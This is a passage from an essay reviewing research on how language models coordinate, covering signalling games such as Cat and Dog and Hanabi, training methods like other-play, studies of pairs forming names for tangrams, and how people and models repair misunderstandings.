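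### Programs that agree with themselves

Code agents have to plan for both animals and both players, so their programs nearly always work with themselves. These are their average scores in Cat and Dog:

| Model | Both roles from one program | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
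| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Average | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |

The middle column rests on only three pairs of programs per model, so Claude's −7.50 may be partly bad luck. Still, GPT-5.2 and Gemini each wrote programs that interpreted one another's signals almost perfectly but did badly with other models' programs. GPT-5.2 can evidently settle on one meaning for the light when it has to write out a complete plan, although it did not when it played Alice one move at a time.

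Pairs of different models averaged −0.51, about what they would get if every pair signalled and Bob read the light correctly 47% of the time. For this signal, whatever the five companies' training text had in common gave the models no better results than guessing would have.

The reason the models took the risk is less clear. Hayler and colleagues suggest that the models reasoned poorly about their partner's beliefs and failed to recognise that no convention existed, but say that their experiments cannot separate the two explanations. They also found that the models strongly disliked paying 5 to remove the wall, so some of the signalling may have come from reluctance to pay rather than confidence in the partner. A version of the game could test this by removing the wall for free and then paying 5 for a correct guess, which would keep the totals the same. If the models took the safe option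 much more often in that version, the false belief in a shared convention would explain less of the risk-taking.

### Stronger models did not reliably do better

Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, which are small by current standards, played the original game as well as anyone could without a convention. As Alice they removed the wall, and as Bob they declined to guess when they saw only the light. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which is roughly 70 times the size of Qwen3-14B, did much worse.

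More reasoning did not help the weaker commercial models either. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 at the low reasoning setting to 0.86 at the high one. Hayler and colleagues found that longer reasoning made such models more likely to imagine a shared convention. Grok 4.1 Fast also scored lower at higher settings, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Newer models give a mixed picture. This is how often they removed the wall when playing Alice:

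| Model | Low reasoning | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

Claude Opus 5 improved greatly with more reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. In a separate set of games, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 5 in all 20 games it played as Alice, which means it always removed the wall. Its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, had always signalled. A model that had learned its partner's habits could therefore be wrong about them after the partner's next release.

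### More than one obvious order

Many code agents chose their signals by ordering the animals and the states of the light, then matching the first animal with the first state. "Cat" comes before "dog" in the alphabet, and "on" comes before "off" in the usual phrase, so a lit bulb means a cat. Other agents treated the light as a binary digit, with off as 0 and on as 1, so off comes first and an unlit bulb means a cat. Strict alphabetical order also puts "off" before "on", so even agents whose stated rule is alphabetical order can disagree.

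Changing the language can reverse the alphabetical order of the animals. In German, *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat). If two agents both treat off as 0 but one reads the game in English and the other in German, an unlit bulb means a cat to one and a dog to the other. Hayler and colleagues point out that agents may well visit the same website in different languages. They tried translating the game and replacing "on" and "off" with red and blue lights. Both changes affected what the text agents did, although the payoffs were the same.

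The models also disagreed in a repeated version of the game. Over ten rounds, Alice had to show a square or a circle to signal whether the blue or the red lever was correct. Grok 4.1 Fast followed the order in the prompt, which listed blue before red and square before circle, so a square meant blue. Gemini 3 Pro put both lists in alphabetical order, so a circle meant blue. DeepSeek V3.2 revealed the correct lever in the first round, then used a square to mean "same as last time" and a circle to mean "changed".

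Gemini's reasoning was careful. It included the point that alphabetical order would give the same result even if the prompt presented the options differently, which is an advantage over Grok's rule. But an argument for one rule over another helps only if the partner produces the same argument and acts on it. Across different models, the programs averaged about 25 points in this game, while revealing the lever every time would have earned 50.

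In a sense, the corpus teaches models too many conventions for this task, including alphabetical order, binary digits, warning lights and taking things in the order they appear. Two models would agree more easily if both had learned only the same single convention.

### Training agents to ignore labels

Before language models, researchers dealt with this problem by stopping agents from using arbitrary labels. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one and are paid only if they pull the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9.

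Agents trained in self-play learn to pull one of the nine levers that pay 1, because they can settle on a particular lever during training. Separately trained agents settle on different ones. Two agents that haven't trained together do better with the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that differs from the rest, like the nine in Schelling's example of three tens and a nine. If they choose at random among the nine equal levers, they earn only about 0.11 on average.

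Other-play is a training method that leads agents to this answer. It pairs an agent with a version of its partner whose view of the game has been relabelled at random, in any way that leaves the payoffs unchanged. If $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the two players' strategies, $\phi$ is a relabelling and $J$ is the average payoff, other-play looks for the strategies that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2))\right]$$

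A plan to pull the 0.9 lever passes this test, but a plan to pull lever three fails because the partner may see lever three as lever eight. In Cat and Dog, the relabelling would swap the animals half the time, so every convention for the light would earn zero on average. An agent trained this way should therefore remove the wall.

Hu and colleagues tested the method in Hanabi, a cooperative card game that has become a standard test of coordination. Players build a stack of cards from 1 to 5 in each of five colours, for a maximum of 25 points. They can see their partner's cards but not their own, and can give only a limited number of hints about a card's colour or number. Players therefore benefit from conventions that let a hint convey more than its literal meaning.

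| Training method | Average with training partner | Average with separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with a card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The card-prediction task trained agents to work out whether a card was safe to play or discard, which encouraged them to act on reliable information. On its own, it helped slightly more than other-play, but using both helped most. Self-play agents had learned peculiar conventions. For example, one agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

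The best agent with both additions also did better with people. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with it and 9.15 with a strong self-play agent. The sample is small, but the agent with both additions scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two.

Other-play has limits even without labels. The algorithm needs to be given the relabellings that leave the game unchanged, and finding them is computationally hard, as Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) note in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*. Some arbitrary conventions also still work after relabelling. One agent in Hu and colleagues' experiment used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", so swapping the colours made no difference. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) suggests that the remaining gap in Hanabi may come from a fundamental problem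 with the algorithm rather than from imperfect training.

A later method avoids conventions more thoroughly. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, trained agents to interpret a partner's earlier moves as if the partner had chosen them at random. If the partner hints that a card is green, the agent learns only that the card is green. Agents trained this way averaged 20.92 points in Hanabi, so players can get most of the available points without conventions.

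Language models have not matched these specialised agents. Hayler and colleagues gave text agents a small version of Hanabi with three colours, three numbers, one life and a maximum score of 9. The agents scored well below the 7.7 that a specially trained agent had achieved. Hayler and colleagues also cite a separate test of the full game, in which the best language models averaged around 15, even with software to help them make deductions, while experienced human players score more than 20. Stronger models did coordinate better with one another in that test, so the mixed results in Cat and Dog may not apply to every game.

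One game of small Hanabi shows how a human convention can mislead a model. The yellow 1 was already on the table, and GPT-5.2 held a useless second copy of it as well as a playable red 1. Gemini 3 Pro hinted "1", which pointed at both cards, and expected GPT-5.2 to play the newer one, the red 1. GPT-5.2 assumed that nobody would hint at a useless card, so it played the older one and lost the team's only life. Human players widely follow this rule, called the Good Touch Principle. Both models may well have learned it, but only GPT-5.2 followed it in this game.

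### When labels settle the matter

Other-play is designed to ignore the kind of label that leads people to meet at Grand Central Station. If one of the nine equal levers had a bright red handle, two people would probably both pull it and earn 1, while agents trained with other-play would still pull the 0.9 lever. In some of Hayler and colleagues' games, language models used labels to do better than any strategy that ignores them.

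Tiny Hanabi Fixed has almost the same structure as Cat and Dog. The first player holds card 1 or card 2 and plays A, B or C. The second player, who also holds a card, sees this move and responds. If both play B, they get 8 whatever their cards are. If the first player uses A and C to signal a card, they can get 10, but a misunderstanding gets them nothing, so the signal is worth using only if the second player understands it more than 80% of the time.

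Code agents from different companies averaged 9.53 in this game and failed completely in only about 3% of cases. They mostly used A to mean card 1 and C to mean card 2. An algorithm that ignores labels would have taken the 8.

This result is good evidence for the argument from shared text, although it comes from only six programs per model. It probably differs from the Cat and Dog result because letters and numbers each have one familiar order, while "on" and "off" have two. English and German speakers also agree that A comes before C. Training text can evidently supply a convention when every obvious rule leads to the same answer. Even so, as text agents, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast scored slightly below 8 when paired with copies of themselves and failed about a fifth of the time.

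The same labels were harmful in the original Tiny Hanabi, where only one strategy always earns 10. It uses A for card 2 and C for card 1. GPT-5.2 found this strategy. Claude Opus 4.5 instead used A for card 1 and B for card 2, which it called natural and memorable. That strategy would average 9 with a partner who also used it. Pairs of different models averaged 6.48, less than the 8 they could have earned by always playing B.

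To study this kind of conflict, Hayler and colleagues built another game in which one lever pays 1.01 and another has a big red arrow pointing to it. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six of its programs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff. Either rule would work if every model followed it.

### Hints that people would understand

The text agents got their best results in Hint-Guess, a game from *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2022). Each card has a number and a letter, and both players can see both hands. The hinter knows which of the guesser's cards is the target and shows one of their own cards as a clue. Both win if the guesser picks a card with the target's number and letter.

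In the easiest case, the hinter has a copy of the target and shows it. If there is no copy, the hinter can show a card with the same number or letter. A harder case requires the guesser to consider what the hinter would have shown for a different target. Suppose that the guesser holds 1B and 2A, while the hinter holds 1B and 3C. If the target were 1B, the hinter would show 1B. So when the hinter shows 3C, the guesser should choose 2A, although the two cards share neither a number nor a letter.

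Hayler and colleagues paired text agents from four companies in this game, including two-card examples like these. In every game of the first three types, the models gave the hint a person would give. In a fourth type, which combined resemblance with reasoning by elimination, they did so 94% of the time and won 92% of games. With larger random hands, they matched the human average of about 75%.

These results show that the models can reason about what a partner would have done, and suggest that training text contributes something that the structure of the game does not. When Ma and colleagues trained agents from scratch, most designs did no better than chance with separately trained partners. Agents with the best design split into two groups, one that hinted with the most similar card and one that hinted with the most different card. They understood others in their own group almost perfectly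 but scored close to zero with the other group.

Both strategies are consistent, but people use the first, in which a hint resembles its target. A shopper who doesn't speak the local language might wave a red hat to ask for strawberries, but would hardly wave it to ask for blueberries. The language models all started with the human strategy. People have no serious alternative to it, whereas they can reasonably interpret a light bulb in more than one way.

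Models could still reason their way past the obvious signal. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 hinted 1C because the target was 1C. Grok 4.1 Fast had a 1C in its hand but sorted both players' cards, noticed that 1C was second in the hinter's list, and guessed the second card in its own list, 2A. Code agents generally used schemes like this and did badly. Two programmers are unlikely to invent the same scheme, even if a rule that covers every possible hand may look more thorough to each of them.

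### Agreeing on principles beforehand

In zero-shot coordination, developers may agree beforehand on a general training rule. Hayler and colleagues propose a counterpart for language models, a short text of coordination principles that every developer would give its agents. They call this text a coordination-friendly definition.

Their first version told agents to avoid arbitrary conventions. It ruled out any action that used a signalling convention that an equivalent one could replace, or that relied on roles the two players could swap. This excluded signalling with the light in Cat and Dog. When the researchers gave the text to Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2, every pairing scored 5 in every game. Without the text, the same pairings had averaged about 3.3. Showing the models worked examples from three other games raised the average to only about 4.3, and with five games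 per pairing that improvement could be chance.

The principles also reduced text agents' failures in six of the nine tasks for Grok 4.1 Fast and five for GPT-5.2. Code agents benefited less. Their average score with other models' programs in Cat and Dog rose from −0.51 to 4.46, and they also did better in the game with the red arrow, but they improved little elsewhere.

The principles made the agents much too cautious in some games. When text agents played the ten-round signalling game with their own copies, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged about 96 points and GPT-5.2 about 83 without the principles. With them, both scored exactly 50 because they took the safe option in every round. They could have used the first round or two to establish what each signal meant and then relied on it. The principles discouraged this because even a convention that two players have just created could have been different,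 which on Lewis's account is true of every convention. A better test would be whether the partner has had any chance to learn the convention.

Caution also weakened the convention that had worked best. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, the principles lowered the average score between different models' code agents from 9.53 to 7.10, below the safe score of 8, apparently because some programs stopped using the signal while others still used it.

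Two cautious agents can block each other. In Brittle Bridge, two players must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn in a row. With the principles, Grok 4.1 Fast avoided the collapses that had sharply lowered its average score, but its failure rate rose from 14% to 30%, as each agent waited for the other to go first. Hayler and colleagues mention a video of two Waymo driverless cars doing much the same at a narrow passage.

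The researchers also had a language model search for better principles, and the result was about a third as long as their own version. It told agents to prefer actions that are reasonable under several plausible interpretations and to avoid those that work only if the partner guesses one unstated reason. This version further improved Grok 4.1 Fast's results as a text agent and modestly improved results between different models' code agents. Neither version helped text agents in small Hanabi.

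All these tests gave both players the same principles. If only one player adopted them, the benefit would depend on that player's role. In Cat and Dog, a cautious Alice can get 5 with almost any partner by removing the wall, because Bob then only has to name the animal in front of him. Bob cannot make her remove the wall, so if she signals instead, a cautious Bob can only decline to guess and get 0.5.

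Hayler and colleagues prefer too much caution to too little, since a false belief in a shared convention can be catastrophic. This is clearly right for two cars on a collision course, but less clearly right when the safe option is poor. If removing the wall left the players with a total of 1 instead of 5, signalling would be worthwhile whenever $s$ was above 0.55, and a ban on arbitrary conventions would lower their expected total in those cases.

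## Agreeing on names for unfamiliar shapes

In Cat and Dog, the players had no chance to agree on what the light meant before they relied on it. People who deal with each other repeatedly can make up a convention, and this might be a difference between people and models. Psychologists study this ability with tangrams, figures made from the seven pieces of an old Chinese puzzle. A tangram may look a bit like a dancer or a rabbit, but it has no established name, so even two people who speak the same language have to agree on one.

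In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) seated eight pairs of students with a screen between partners and gave each student the same 12 figures. One student, the director, had the figures in a set order and described them so that the other, the matcher, could put theirs in the same order. They could talk as much as they liked. Each pair did this six times, with a new order every time.

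One director began by describing a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". By the fourth round, the director had shortened this to "the ice skater". On average, directors used 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the last, and the number of times they spoke about each figure fell from 3.7 to about one. Only 2% of the figures ended up in the wrong place. Eight pairs is a small sample, but *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, a later paper by Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), lists several other studies with the same pattern. *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025) also reports that people established names in an experiment with 151 pairs.

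Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs attribute the shortening to the director and matcher working together. The director proposes a description, and the matcher either shows that it isn't enough or accepts it, perhaps just by letting the conversation move on. Once both have accepted "the ice skater", the director no longer needs to describe the figure's arms. The share of figures that needed only one description and one acceptance rose from 18% in the first round to 84% in the last.

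Descriptions got shorter partly because fewer figures were left to choose from as a round went on, but this mattered mainly in the first round. Each figure in that round took about 4.6 fewer words than the one before it, compared with only 0.4 fewer in the last round. The drop had to shrink somewhat, since an 8-word description can't be shortened much, but it also fell as a share of the average description, from about 11% to 5%. By the last round, the pairs were mostly relying on names they had already accepted.

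The names are also specific to each pair. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that wording varies less within one pair's conversation than between pairs discussing the same objects. In 1996, Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark called a pair's temporary agreement on a name a conceptual pact. Some researchers keep the word "convention" for names that a whole community uses. On Lewis's account, a pact seems to count as a convention too, for a population of two, since the pair could have settled on "the dancer" instead.

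### GPT-5 with people and with itself

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Cameron Jones and colleagues gave a similar game to people and to GPT-5, which can process images. They recruited 168 undergraduates and kept the data of the 109 who finished. Some of the others did not finish because a partner disconnected.

Each pair had a grid of 10 tangrams that looked vaguely like people. In each of 50 rounds, the director typed a description of one figure and the matcher chose a figure from the grid. The matcher could not reply, but both players then saw the figure the director had meant and the one the matcher had chosen. They swapped roles after every round, and each figure was described once in every block of ten rounds. GPT-5 received the same instructions as the students, plus some formatting details for its answers. The students did not know whether their partner was a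 person.

| Pair | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end | Words at the start | Words at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58 | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | between the other two | about 30 |

The copies of GPT-5 improved quickly, reaching 86% in the second block. Jones and colleagues argue that the low starting score makes this improvement more interesting, because the copies should have done well from the beginning if they understood each other merely by being the same model. Instead, they needed to play together first, which suggests that they were building that understanding during the game.

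Copies of GPT-5 described the shapes differently from people. The researchers had a smaller model sort the descriptions, and it classed 68% of those between people as analogies, such as "the ice skater", compared with 5% of those between copies of GPT-5. The copies mostly listed triangles, diamonds and angles, or mixed such details with an analogy, and they hardly shortened their messages.

They did keep their wording stable. Jones and colleagues measured this by comparing the set of words $A$ in one description with the set $B$ in the pair's previous description of the same figure:

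$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Word overlap is the number of words two descriptions share divided by the number of different words in both together. By the last block it was 0.43 for two people and 0.30 for mixed pairs, while the copies of GPT-5 scored about twice as high as people. But shortening a description lowers the score. If "ice skater with arms out front" becomes "ice skater", the score is only 2/6, or 0.33, even though every word of the new description comes from the old one. A pair that repeats the same 56 words scores 1. The copies' higher score therefore doesn't show that they agreed more firmly than people did.

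### A model that writes more like a person

GPT-5's long, geometric descriptions might have caused the students' confusion. In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. They compared 39 games between a person and this version with 39 between a person and the original version and 32 between two people.

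With the new instructions, messages in the mixed pairs became about as short as those between people, and 59% of the students who played with the new version believed it was human, compared with 12% for the original. Accuracy improved slightly, but both accuracy and the overlap in wording remained well below the levels reached by pairs of people.

Jones and colleagues conclude that partners need a "shared interpretative stance", meaning that they perceive and categorise the figures in compatible ways and can build on each other's descriptions. Two copies of GPT-5 have the same architecture, training data and prompt, which may give them such a stance. A person and GPT-5 may lack it, even when both write in the same style.

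The starting scores in the first experiment don't quite fit this explanation. If two copies saw the figures the same way and a person saw them differently, the copies should have had a clear advantage in the first block, but they scored only 56%, compared with 54% for the mixed pairs. Their advantage appeared later, after the players had seen which figure each description referred to.

Memory may explain part of the gap. A language model can look back at every earlier message word for word, so a GPT-5 matcher could recognise a long description and choose the same figure as last time. A student would struggle to remember ten descriptions of 56 words each. But the gap remained in the second experiment, where the descriptions were short enough to remember, so memory can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps a person who learns that "leaping dancer" meant a certain figure can look again and see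 the dancer, whereas GPT-5 can't always see it.

In the first experiment, students also sent longer messages to GPT-5 than to other students. Most players kept more of a description's wording if it had succeeded the last time, but GPT-5 showed no significant tendency to do this when describing figures to a person. It did show this tendency with the new instructions, but the mixed pairs still lagged behind.

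Two copies of the new version coordinated very accurately with messages as short as people's. This result calls for some caution because the researchers had used games between copies to adjust the instructions until the messages looked right. The instructions also told the model to shorten its messages, which people do without prompting. Even so, the copies had to agree on which few words to keep, and both had to understand them.

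### Whether the wording belonged to the pair

Two speakers may use the same words because they have agreed on them, or because anyone would use those words for that shape. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, separated these explanations by making artificial pairs from the transcripts of real ones. They combined rounds from two pairs that had never interacted, matching rounds in which the players described the same figure at about the same stage of the game. If players agree on names with a particular partner, the artificial pairs should share less vocabulary than the real ones.

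In real pairs of people, about one turn in five contained vocabulary that both partners used. This hardly ever happened in artificial pairs, whose members had never interacted. For copies of GPT-5, the figure was about 98% in both real and artificial pairs, which suggests that the overlap came from their training and from the shapes themselves.

This weakens one piece of evidence from Jones and colleagues, because two copies can overlap heavily in wording without having agreed on anything. But the measure could hardly have detected an agreement between copies if there was one, because a turn counted if it contained at least one shared item, and GPT-5's turns were about eight times as long as people's. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some overlap was almost inevitable in turns of that length.

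Common vocabulary also can't explain why Jones and colleagues' copies improved from 56% to 99%, because they had the same vocabulary in the first block, when they often failed. Wang and colleagues' copies succeeded in about 95% of rounds, so they had much less room to improve, and their success declined as the game went on. They also had fewer chances to reuse a name. Each session ended as soon as a model revealed the label that identified the target, so copies referred to each figure 1.72 times on average, compared with 3.93 times for people.

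### Pairs that got worse with practice

Zeng and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion than Jones and colleagues. They replaced the tangrams with pictures of 12 baskets, which the director described so that the matcher could put them in order. The matcher also had a few extra baskets to rule out. The same player directed in all four rounds, and the two could talk freely by text. Of the 89 pairs, 32 were two people, 18 were two copies of GPT-5.2, and the rest were mixed.

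Pairs of people improved their accuracy from about 80% to over 90%, and used fewer words each round. One pair settled on "scary rodent" for a basket. Pairs of GPT-5.2 copies began at 92% and fell to 90%, 84% and then 77%. They used nearly 1,400 words per round, or about 115 per basket, and this did not decrease. The matcher often repeated the whole description and asked for confirmation, although the director had already said enough. When GPT-5.2 directed a person, accuracy began at about 85% and fell by roughly 15 percentage points per round.

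Part of this decline has little to do with names, because in later rounds GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order or switched to a different basket. A director who does this will cause errors even if the partner understands every description. Zeng and colleagues also told the model that feedback from the previous round showed "DIFFERENT baskets", although the same 12 came back each time in a new order. If the model took this literally, it had less reason to apply an old name again.

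The experiments differed in several other ways that could explain the disagreement.

| | Jones and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5, low reasoning | GPT-5.2, no reasoning |
| Objects to describe | 10 tangrams | 12 baskets |
| Director | Alternates every round | Always the same player |
| Exchange | One description, then a choice | Free conversation |
| Feedback | After every choice | After each set of 12 |
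| Times each object comes up | 5 | 4 |

Feedback after every choice is probably important because it immediately shows both players what a description meant, so they can repeat it with some confidence or try something else. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs cite an earlier finding that speakers shorten their descriptions only if their listener can speak in return. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiment shortened theirs without hearing a word from the matcher, perhaps because the feedback took the place of spoken replies. Swapping roles may also help, since each player can then repeat the partner's wording.

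The reasoning setting may matter too. When Zeng and colleagues allowed GPT-5.2 some reasoning, pairs of copies scored between 83% and 100% in every round, with no steady decline. The researchers see no sign of conventions because accuracy didn't steadily improve either. But they ran each of these settings only once or twice, and a pair that starts at 92% or 100% has little or no room to improve.

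The two groups also disagree about what would count as success. Zeng and colleagues expect partners with common ground to need fewer words, which is true of people. But Lewis's definition doesn't require a convention to be short. If two copies always use the same 56 words for a figure because each expects the other to recognise them, they have a convention, even if it is cumbersome. They have no reason to shorten it, since models haven't learned to avoid typing another 50 words.

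### Rewarding short messages that work

Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) used training to supply that reason in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*. They began with Gemma 3, a fairly small Google model that anyone can download, and had it describe pictures to another model in simulated games. Each game used four pictures, which came up five times each.

On each turn, the speaker model produced four messages, and the listener model guessed a picture from each. Suppose the messages were "the skater with both arms out in front", "the ice skater", "the skater" and "the thin one", and only the last led to a wrong guess. Training would then favour "the skater" over the other three, because it was the shortest message that led to a correct guess. The researchers did not directly reward the model for reusing words from earlier turns.

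It learned to do so anyway. In games with human listeners, the trained model's messages about photographs became 41% shorter, while its success rate increased by about 15%. With tangrams, messages became 29% shorter and success increased by 27%. People also responded faster to this model than to one trained only for success, which was accurate but whose messages became 7% longer over a game. A model trained only for brevity sent messages so uninformative that GPT-5-mini, acting as the listener, did little better than guess.

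A standard version of Gemma, with its usual post-training, neither shortened its messages about photographs nor settled on consistent wording. Its pretraining data presumably included many conversations in which people shorten a name after using it a few times, but Gemma did the same only after a modest amount of extra training. This supports the suspicion that a model's habits in conversation depend more on post-training than on pretraining data.

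The trained model succeeded with people where GPT-5 largely failed, but its task was easier. Its listeners chose among four pictures instead of ten and never had to describe pictures themselves. A person who learns the model's name for a picture has adapted to the model. Vaduguru and colleagues did not test whether the model would adopt a name that a person proposed, something mixed pairs in the other experiments found difficult.

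### Partners from different companies

In these experiments, models as well as people could negotiate conventions. Copies of GPT-5 improved by playing together and kept to descriptions that had worked. "Negotiate" is a strong word for this, since the copies could only describe, choose and look at the result, but the students in the same experiment were limited to the same actions.

Still, the copies' results come from self-play, whereas the students, like the merged firms in Weber and Camerer's experiment, had to overcome any differences in how they saw the figures. The fair equivalent for language models is cross-play.

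Vaduguru and colleagues partly tested this. They paired GPT-5-mini, from OpenAI, with speakers based on Gemma and on Pixtral, a model from Mistral. After training, both speakers sent shorter messages as the game went on, and GPT-5-mini continued to understand them. The Pixtral speaker's average message fell from 8.95 words to 7.74. But GPT-5-mini only had to choose a picture, so these games show that a model can follow names used by another company's model, but not that the two can settle on names together.

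Zeng and colleagues did let models from different companies talk to each other, in a small follow-up. They paired GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro and with Claude Opus 4.5, and tried each pairing with the roles both ways round. These are the percentages of baskets in the right place:

| Pair | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 92 | 90 | 84 | 77 |
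| Two copies of GPT-5.2, low reasoning | 100 | 92 | 100 | 92 |
| GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro | 92 | 71 | 75 | 50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 | 83 | 83 | 75 | 50 |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 25 | 42 | 50 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | 33 | 50 | 50 | 63 |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini understood each other nearly as well in the first round as two copies of GPT-5.2 did. We would expect this from the argument from shared text, since the partners had no history to draw on. But they did worse in later rounds and ended at 50% in both arrangements. GPT-5.2 and Claude did badly from the start. Even when they improved, they were still far behind pairs of people by the last round.

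These results don't support the idea that models from different companies form conventions as copies of one model do, but they are too few to count heavily against it. Zeng and colleagues ran each pairing at most twice, so a score may depend on a single set of 12 baskets. They also never paired Gemini or Claude with a copy of itself. Claude may have been poor at this task, or at following instructions that the researchers had developed with OpenAI's models, in which case it would have done badly with any partner.

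Jones and colleagues' game would be a better test, because copies of GPT-5 clearly improved at it. Researchers could pair GPT-5 with another company's model, and pair that model with its own copy. If the mixed pairs rose towards 99%, shared text would seem to be enough for two models to build on each other's descriptions. If each model did well with its copy but the mixed pairs stalled near 70%, as GPT-5 did with people, the copies' success would depend on something narrower than shared text.

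## How people and models clear up misunderstandings

Two people settling on a name for a tangram will sometimes misunderstand each other, as people do in almost any conversation. They then clear up the misunderstanding, a process called repair. *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) measured how often this happens in relaxed conversations between families and friends, recorded in 12 languages from five continents, including Mandarin, Siwu from Ghana and Argentine Sign Language. In 48.5 hours of conversation, listeners signalled a problem with what someone had just said 2,053 times, or about once every 1.4 minutes.

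Three forms made up about 92% of these signals. A listener can say "Huh?" without specifying the problem, ask about a particular part with a question such as "Who?", or offer a guess for the speaker to confirm, such as "You mean Anna?"

Suppose Ana tells Ben, "Leave the key with the woman at number nine." If a lorry drowns her out, Ben says "Huh?" and Ana has to repeat the whole sentence. If he missed only the number, he can ask "Number what?" and she answers "Nine." If he thinks she said five, he can ask "Number five?" and she answers "No, nine" before he acts on the mistake.

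Saying "Huh?" takes the least work from Ben but leaves most of the work to Ana. Dingemanse and colleagues found that speakers of all 12 languages tend to choose the most specific form they can. They estimated that listeners use an open form like "Huh?" 39% of the time in ordinary conditions, but 76% to 78% of the time when there is noise, people talk over each other or the listener is busy with something else. If "Huh?" doesn't solve the problem, listeners use an open form again only about 17% of the time. The listener's question and the speaker's answer together are only about as long as the remark that caused the trouble.

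The pattern hardly varied between languages, so repair seems to be common to people in general rather than specific to any one culture. This complicates the analogy with shared training text, because strangers from different countries who lack common conventions can still ask each other what they mean. The recordings don't show how well this works, though, since the speakers mostly knew each other and shared a language.

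Repair may also work less well in writing than in speech. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* found that Reddit users often start repairs but don't complete them. Edited prose probably contains even fewer complete repairs, because good editors remove misunderstandings. A language model may therefore have read relatively little of the back-and-forth that children hear every day.

### How people build common ground

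Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described the wider process in 1991 and called it grounding, the work people do together to reach a mutual understanding. On their account, Ana's instruction doesn't become common ground just because she has said it. Ben also has to give some sign that he has understood, for example by saying "OK" or by asking what time the woman gets home, which only makes sense if he has followed.

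People only need to be as sure that they've understood each other as their purpose requires. A nurse may repeat a dose back to a doctor, while someone listening to gossip may not ask about a name they missed. People also try to keep their combined effort low, which explains why Ben asks "Number five?" instead of "Huh?". The more specific question takes him a little more work but saves Ana a good deal.

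### Whether models ask when they are unsure

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023), by Omar Shaikh and others, tested whether a language model in the place of an expert listener, such as a teacher talking to a student, would ask for clarification, acknowledge what the other person had said or ask a follow-up question. Early chat models such as GPT-3.5 often left these steps out.

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, then studied logs of real conversations with ChatGPT and Bing Chat. Users asked for or offered clarification in 6% of their turns, compared with 2% for the models, and asked roughly 16 times as many follow-up questions as the models did. The models now produced too many acknowledgements rather than too few, which could give users a false sense that the model had understood.

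In the comparison conversations, where a person played the assistant, the assistants also clarified in only 2% of their turns, so the gap in clarification is weaker evidence of a problem than it looks. An assistant that rarely asks questions may have received clear requests. The users' corrections are better evidence of a problem. Repairs and rewordings made up about 23% of people's turns with the models, but 7% with human assistants. The tasks differed, however, so the models may have faced harder requests.

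In 45% of their turns, the models said more than the user wanted instead of asking for clarification. Human assistants did this in 5% of theirs. An answer that covers several interpretations can work well for a person, who can skip the irrelevant parts, but it is less useful to an agent that must act on one interpretation.

More recent studies suggest that models often notice ambiguity but don't act on it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models could often tell that a question was ambiguous when researchers asked them to judge it, but rarely asked for clarification when they had to answer it. Giving them retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask, whether or not the question was ambiguous. Perhaps the documents make one interpretation seem more certain than it is.

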